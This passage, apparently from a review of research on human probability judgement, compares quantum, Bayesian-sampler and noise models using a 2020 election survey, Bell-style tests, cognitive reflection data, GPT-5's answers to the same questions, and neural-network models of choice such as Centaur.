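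Tull and Ozawa accept that a model that copies every frequency from the data explains nothing. Such a model does not predict the QQ equality and would have fitted the polls equally well if the equality had failed. They say a quantum model that accounted for a large set of answers with very few adjustable parameters would still be compelling. Their theorem shows only that no pattern in such answers can make quantum probability *necessary*, so researchers must choose between the theories by how much they explain and how well they predict.

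### Bell inequalities

According to Tull and Ozawa, only data from joint decisions, in which a person makes two judgements in parallel, could exclude classical models. Physicists use a similar test, based on a theorem that John Bell published in 1964, to show that pairs of particles do not behave classically.

In one of Tull and Ozawa's suggested experiments, participants watch a video and answer one question about its sound and one about its picture. The sound question is either A ("Was it loud?") or A′ ("Was it far away?"). The picture question is either B ("Was it red?") or B′ ("Was it natural?"). Suppose that each participant's state after the video settles what the answer to each of the four questions would be, although nobody answers more than two. If the answers to A and B agree, those to B and A′ agree, and those to A′ and B′ agree, then the answers to A and B′ must agree as well.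 Writing S for the probability that two answers are the same, it follows that

S(A, B) + S(A′, B) + S(A′, B′) − S(A, B′) ≤ 2.

This is a Bell inequality. The limit still holds if people answer partly at random, because the result is then an average of cases that each obey it. Quantum models can reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for example when each of the first three pairs of answers agrees about 85 per cent of the time and the last pair about 15 per cent.

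A violation would count only if the answer about the sound did not depend on which question the person heard about the picture, and vice versa. Physicists call this condition no-signalling. If the questions influence each other, a classical model that includes that influence can explain the results. Researchers have often claimed to find violations in how people combine concepts, but Tull and Ozawa report that none of the data behind these claims satisfied no-signalling. They consider this the greatest obstacle, because the parts of a mind are unlikely to work in isolation.

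Even a violation that met the condition would exclude only classical models with separate processes for the sound and the picture. Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical model in which people answer one question and then the other could still reproduce the data. Physicists can place two particles so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time, but psychologists have no comparable way to separate two judgements that one person makes.

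## Testing the rival models on many answers at once, 2014 to the present

Researchers cannot use the conjunction fallacy alone to choose between theories, because averaging, evidential support, noisy counting and quantum probability can all produce it. They have therefore begun to collect many linked answers from each person and to fit each theory to all of them. In the largest such study, a model that combines quantum probability with a random drift predicted people's answers much better than the Bayesian sampler did, but nearly all of its advantage came from the drift. For choices between gambles, neural networks now predict behaviour better than prospect theory does, but what they have learned is harder to interpret.

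### Why one fallacy is a weak test

A theory with even one adjustable number can usually match whether a person rates "A and B" as more likely than B, but several linked answers are harder to match. Suppose someone gives Biden a 40 per cent chance of winning Ohio, a 60 per cent chance of winning Michigan, and a 90 per cent chance of winning Michigan if he wins Ohio. Under classical probability, these three numbers fix every other answer about the two states. He must have a 36 per cent chance of winning both, a 64 per cent chance of winning at least one, and a 60 per cent chance of winning Ohio if he wins Michigan.

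Costello and Watts's weather experiments, published in 2014, and those of Zhu and colleagues were steps towards testing the models on many answers at once, but the analyses covered one pair of events at a time. With three events, each event belongs to two pairs, so a probability chosen to fit the answers about one pair may spoil the fit to the other.

This kind of test leaves out theories that cover only some of the questions, but their omission is not evidence against them. For example, neither averaging nor Tentori and Crupi's account of support has an agreed rule for "how likely is A, given B?"

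### Seventy-eight questions about an election

For *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (2024), Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues recruited 1,451 Americans online shortly before the 2020 presidential election and paid each $2.25 for about 25 minutes' work. They excluded 289 who failed an attention check, seemed to be bots or left questions unanswered, and analysed the other 1,162.

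Each person judged the chances of results in three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada, on a slider from 0 to 100. Six questions were about one candidate in one state, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio. The rest were about two states, with 24 using "and", 24 using "or" and 24 asking how likely one result was given another. After pilot experiments, the researchers had picked states that seemed likely to produce fallacies, so the results provide little evidence of how often people make such mistakes in general.

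People committed a conjunction fallacy in 59.4 per cent of the judgements with "and". According to Huang and colleagues, 62 per cent of these were double fallacies, in which the combination seemed more probable than either of its parts. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, recounted the fallacies for 553 of the same people and put the share at 37 per cent. The two papers' figures for single and double fallacies are nearly reversed (38 and 62 per cent in one, 63 and 37 per cent in the other), so one of them has probably swapped the labels. Even on the lower count, more than a fifth of all the judgements with "and" were double fallacies, which neither averaging nor the original quantum model of Linda can produce except by chance.

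Chance may have produced many of these fallacies. Moving the slider at random would produce a fallacy on two thirds of the combinations, and half of those fallacies would be double, because each of three random numbers is equally likely to be the highest, the middle or the lowest. The participants did only a little better than that. Their answers were not entirely random, since every model in the study fitted them better than random guessing did, but Huang and colleagues concede that their one attention check was a soft measure of how engaged people were.

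Random answers cannot explain the other main result. People's estimates of the chances that Biden would win a state and that Trump would win it added up to about 120 per cent, when they should have added up to 100, or slightly less if someone else might win. This violated binary complementarity, which earlier studies had mostly confirmed.

The same excess appeared throughout the study. The 78 questions form 39 complementary pairs, such as "Biden wins both Ohio and Michigan" and "Trump wins Ohio or Trump wins Michigan". The probabilities in each pair should add up to 100, so coherent answers would average 50, but people's answers averaged about 60. The probabilities of the four possible results in two states should also add up to 100, and Imannezhad and colleagues found that people's totals differed from 100 by 125 points on average.

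Huang and colleagues suggest that a Trump supporter might expect Biden to win Michigan but hesitate to give Trump a low chance there. The wording may also have mattered, because the questions were about two rivals winning, not about an event and its negation, such as Biden winning and Biden not winning. Whatever the cause, the noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the original quantum model all imply that complementary answers add up to 100 on average.

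### How the quantum sequential sampler works

Huang and colleagues' own model, the quantum sequential sampler, has two stages. The first produces a person's private probabilities, and the second turns each one into a position on the slider.

Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.60, B a probability of 0.30, and B given A a probability of 0.60. Considering A first and then B gives the combination

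0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

For the opposite order, the model subtracts an adjustable number o, representing quantum interference. If o is 0.10, "B and then A" has a probability of 0.26. As in the earlier model of Linda, people start with the likelier event, so they give "A and B" a probability of 0.36, more than the 0.30 they give B. When o is zero, the order makes no difference and the model follows the rules of classical probability, under which these three starting beliefs are inconsistent.

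The model uses one value of o for all three pairs of states. If that value would make some probability impossible, the model replaces it with the nearest permissible one. The QQ equality can then fail, and the model has to use POVMs, the broader class of quantum measurements.

In the second stage, the possible answers begin as a spread centred on 50 and drift along the scale in small random steps. For a private probability P, the rates of moving up and down are

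up: αP + 1 + b

down: α(1 − P) + 1.

The number α determines how strongly the belief affects the answer, and a positive b pushes every answer upwards. With α = 38 and b = 5, the values Huang and colleagues use in an illustration, a belief of 0.36 has an upward rate of 19.7 and a downward rate of 25.3, so the answer tends to fall below 50. For the opposite event, with a belief of 0.64, the rates are 30.3 and 14.7. The second answer rises faster than the first one falls, so when the process stops after a fixed time, the two add up to more than 100. If b were zero, the two drifts would be equal and opposite.

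Because b is the same for every question, the model predicts roughly the same excess for every complementary pair, which matches the data. But b only measures how much people overestimate, and the model doesn't explain why they do.

In this model, double fallacies, where a combination is rated above both of its parts, also come only from the random steps, not from belief itself. This is because "A and then B" can never be more probable than A, and b raises all answers alike. The noise model explains double fallacies better, because its extra error for combined events can produce them even in average answers.

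### The comparison with the Bayesian sampler

In the Bayesian sampler, people count a few imagined cases and then correct the result towards 50 per cent. To fit it to 78 answers, Huang and colleagues needed nine adjustable numbers per person: six private probabilities, two sample sizes and the strength of the correction. Their own model needed ten: the same six probabilities plus o, α, b and the width of the starting spread.

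They scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion, which combines a measure of how badly the model fits with a penalty for flexibility. Lower scores are better, and with 78 answers, each adjustable number in a model adds about 4.4 points. They also fitted the models to all the questions except those with "and", used the fitted models to predict the answers left out, and then did the same for "or". *Quantum Sequential Sampler* (2023), an earlier conference paper by the same group, gives the scores for random guessing on the left-out answers.

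| Model | Adjustable numbers | Score on all answers | Misfit to unseen "and" answers | Misfit to unseen "or" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 718.4 | 221.1 | 221.1 |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Sequential sampler with o fixed at zero | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Quantum sequential sampler | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |

The quantum sequential sampler scored 46 points better than the Bayesian sampler after the penalty and fitted 66 per cent of the participants better. It also predicted the unseen "and" answers much better, while the Bayesian sampler's predictions of those answers were worse than guessing. The Bayesian sampler predicted the "or" answers slightly better.

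Most of this advantage has little to do with quantum probability. Fixing o at zero makes the private probabilities classical but reduces the advantage over the Bayesian sampler by less than 2 points, so about 96 per cent of it comes from the way beliefs turn into answers. Interference does seem to matter for some people. It significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 people, when about 58 would be expected by chance, although the earlier conference paper reported 403. But o was the only part of the model that could make conjunction fallacies systematic. Huang and colleagues did not test a classical version that could produce them in another way, such as through extra error for combined events. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model needs some way to produce these fallacies than that it needs quantum interference.

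The Bayesian sampler was also at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues' original version assumes that people report their best estimate, which can take only a few values when they imagine only a few cases. A slider allows 101 values, so this version would give most of them a probability of zero. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that people report a random value from the range they consider plausible, which makes the model's predictions more scattered.

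A small change would also let the Bayesian sampler overestimate. Its correction works like adding equal numbers of imaginary cases for and against an event. If someone who samples five cases instead added two in favour and half a case against, the average answers for an event and its opposite would add up to

(5 + 2 × 2) / (5 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.2,

which is what the election study found. Huang and colleagues did not test an uneven correction like this, so their results count against the Bayesian sampler with an even correction and not against sampling in general.

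Huang and colleagues also fitted both models to Zhu and colleagues' older data on the weather. The Bayesian sampler came out slightly ahead, with a total of 1,607 against 1,614 over five pairs of events. Huang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people are used to thinking about different kinds of weather together and have no favourite to support, but say they are basically unsure. The larger margin may therefore be specific to elections or to the slider.

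### Reflection and fallacies

At the end of the election study, people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Its three questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The more questions people got right, the fewer conjunction fallacies they committed. Disjunction fallacies followed a similar but weaker pattern, with the clearest drop among people who got all three questions right.

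Huang and colleagues followed this up in *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities* (2024). They calculated 16 sums of judgements that should each equal 1 under classical probability. The sums were closer to 1 for people with higher test scores. The quantum sequential sampler reproduced this trend better than the Bayesian sampler and the noise model, though its fit also had limits.

They speculate that quantum probability describes quick, intuitive thinking and classical probability describes slower, analytic thinking. A simpler possibility is that some people take more care than others. Someone who hurries through 78 questions for $2.25 is also likely to hurry through the bat-and-ball problem, and haste would produce both the fallacies and the low score even if quick and slow thinking follow the same rules.

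Imannezhad and colleagues put the same 78 questions to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In each of 553 sessions, they gave it the age, gender, education and home state of one participant, and let it see only its last seven answers. Of its judgements with "and", 18.8 per cent were fallacies, against 58.5 per cent for the 553 people, and almost none were double fallacies. Its complementary answers added up to 100 almost exactly. Its conjunction fallacy rate fell to 12.9 per cent when the questions were about unnamed candidates in 2028, so knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain its good performance. Sessions with more conjunction fallacies also had more disjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.03 for people), as the original quantum model predicts. They caution that this may be a floor effect, since GPT-5 committed so few fallacies of either kind. Complementarity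 alone could also produce the link. If opposite answers always add up to 100, then rating "A or B" below A means rating "neither A nor B" above "not A", so every disjunction fallacy comes with a conjunction fallacy.

### Neural networks that search for theories of choice

In research on gambles, data sets became large enough that computers could use them to search for a theory. In 2021, Joshua Peterson, Griffiths and colleagues published the best-known search, which used people's choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. Earlier experiments had typically used a few dozen pairs.

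A psychologist who tests prospect theory normally chooses a formula for the value curve and estimates its exponent. Peterson and colleagues instead had a neural network learn the curve. They first allowed it any value curve but made it follow expected utility in every other respect. Then they let it distort the probabilities too, and afterward removed further restrictions one at a time. If predictions improved at any step, this showed that the restriction they had just removed did not describe how people choose.

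With enough data, the networks learned curves much like those of prospect theory. But the most accurate network evaluated both gambles together, which means that how people value one gamble depends on the other. Prospect theory cannot reproduce this because it values each gamble separately. Peterson and colleagues then built a more interpretable model with two value curves and two probability curves, whose weights depend on the pair of gambles. It predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted network, but a neural network still sets the weights, so this part of the theory remains hard to put into words.

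A network trained on a large data set can also learn habits specific to one group of participants. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported that networks trained on these online choices predicted choices from laboratory experiments less well, and they attributed much of the difference to online participants choosing more randomly. The election study may have the same problem.

### Centaur and its critics

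Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues went further in 2025 with Centaur, a single model for many kinds of experiment. They started with Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also made good predictions after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story in which magic carpets replaced spaceships.

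Critics questioned whether Centaur resembles a mind. Jeffrey Bowers, the critic of Bayesian models, and his colleagues found that it could recall lists of up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same letter. Centaur should then have given that letter, but in some tasks it still predicted the participants' original choices better than the specialised models did. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that it could use without understanding the task.

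These results make it risky to use Centaur for a new kind of experiment, or to treat its inner workings as an explanation of what people do, although its predictions remain as accurate as before on experiments like those in its training data.

Accurate prediction still helps in building theories, because it indicates how much of people's behaviour is regular enough to explain. If a readable theory predicts as well as the best network, little is left to find in those data. If it predicts worse, the choices on which the two disagree are a good place to look. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using experts' ratings. In their first theory, people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this theory got wrong. By studying those choices, the researchers arrived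 at a better theory, in which people weigh the two strategies together. The new theory, which can be stated in one sentence, fitted about as well as Centaur.

Without that last step, prediction does not answer the question Wason, Tversky and Kahneman raised about whether people follow the rules of logic and probability and, if not, what they do instead. A network could predict exactly who will rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" without showing whether those people misread the question, imagined too few cases or relied on resemblance. This matters in practice because clearer wording helps only those who misread the question.
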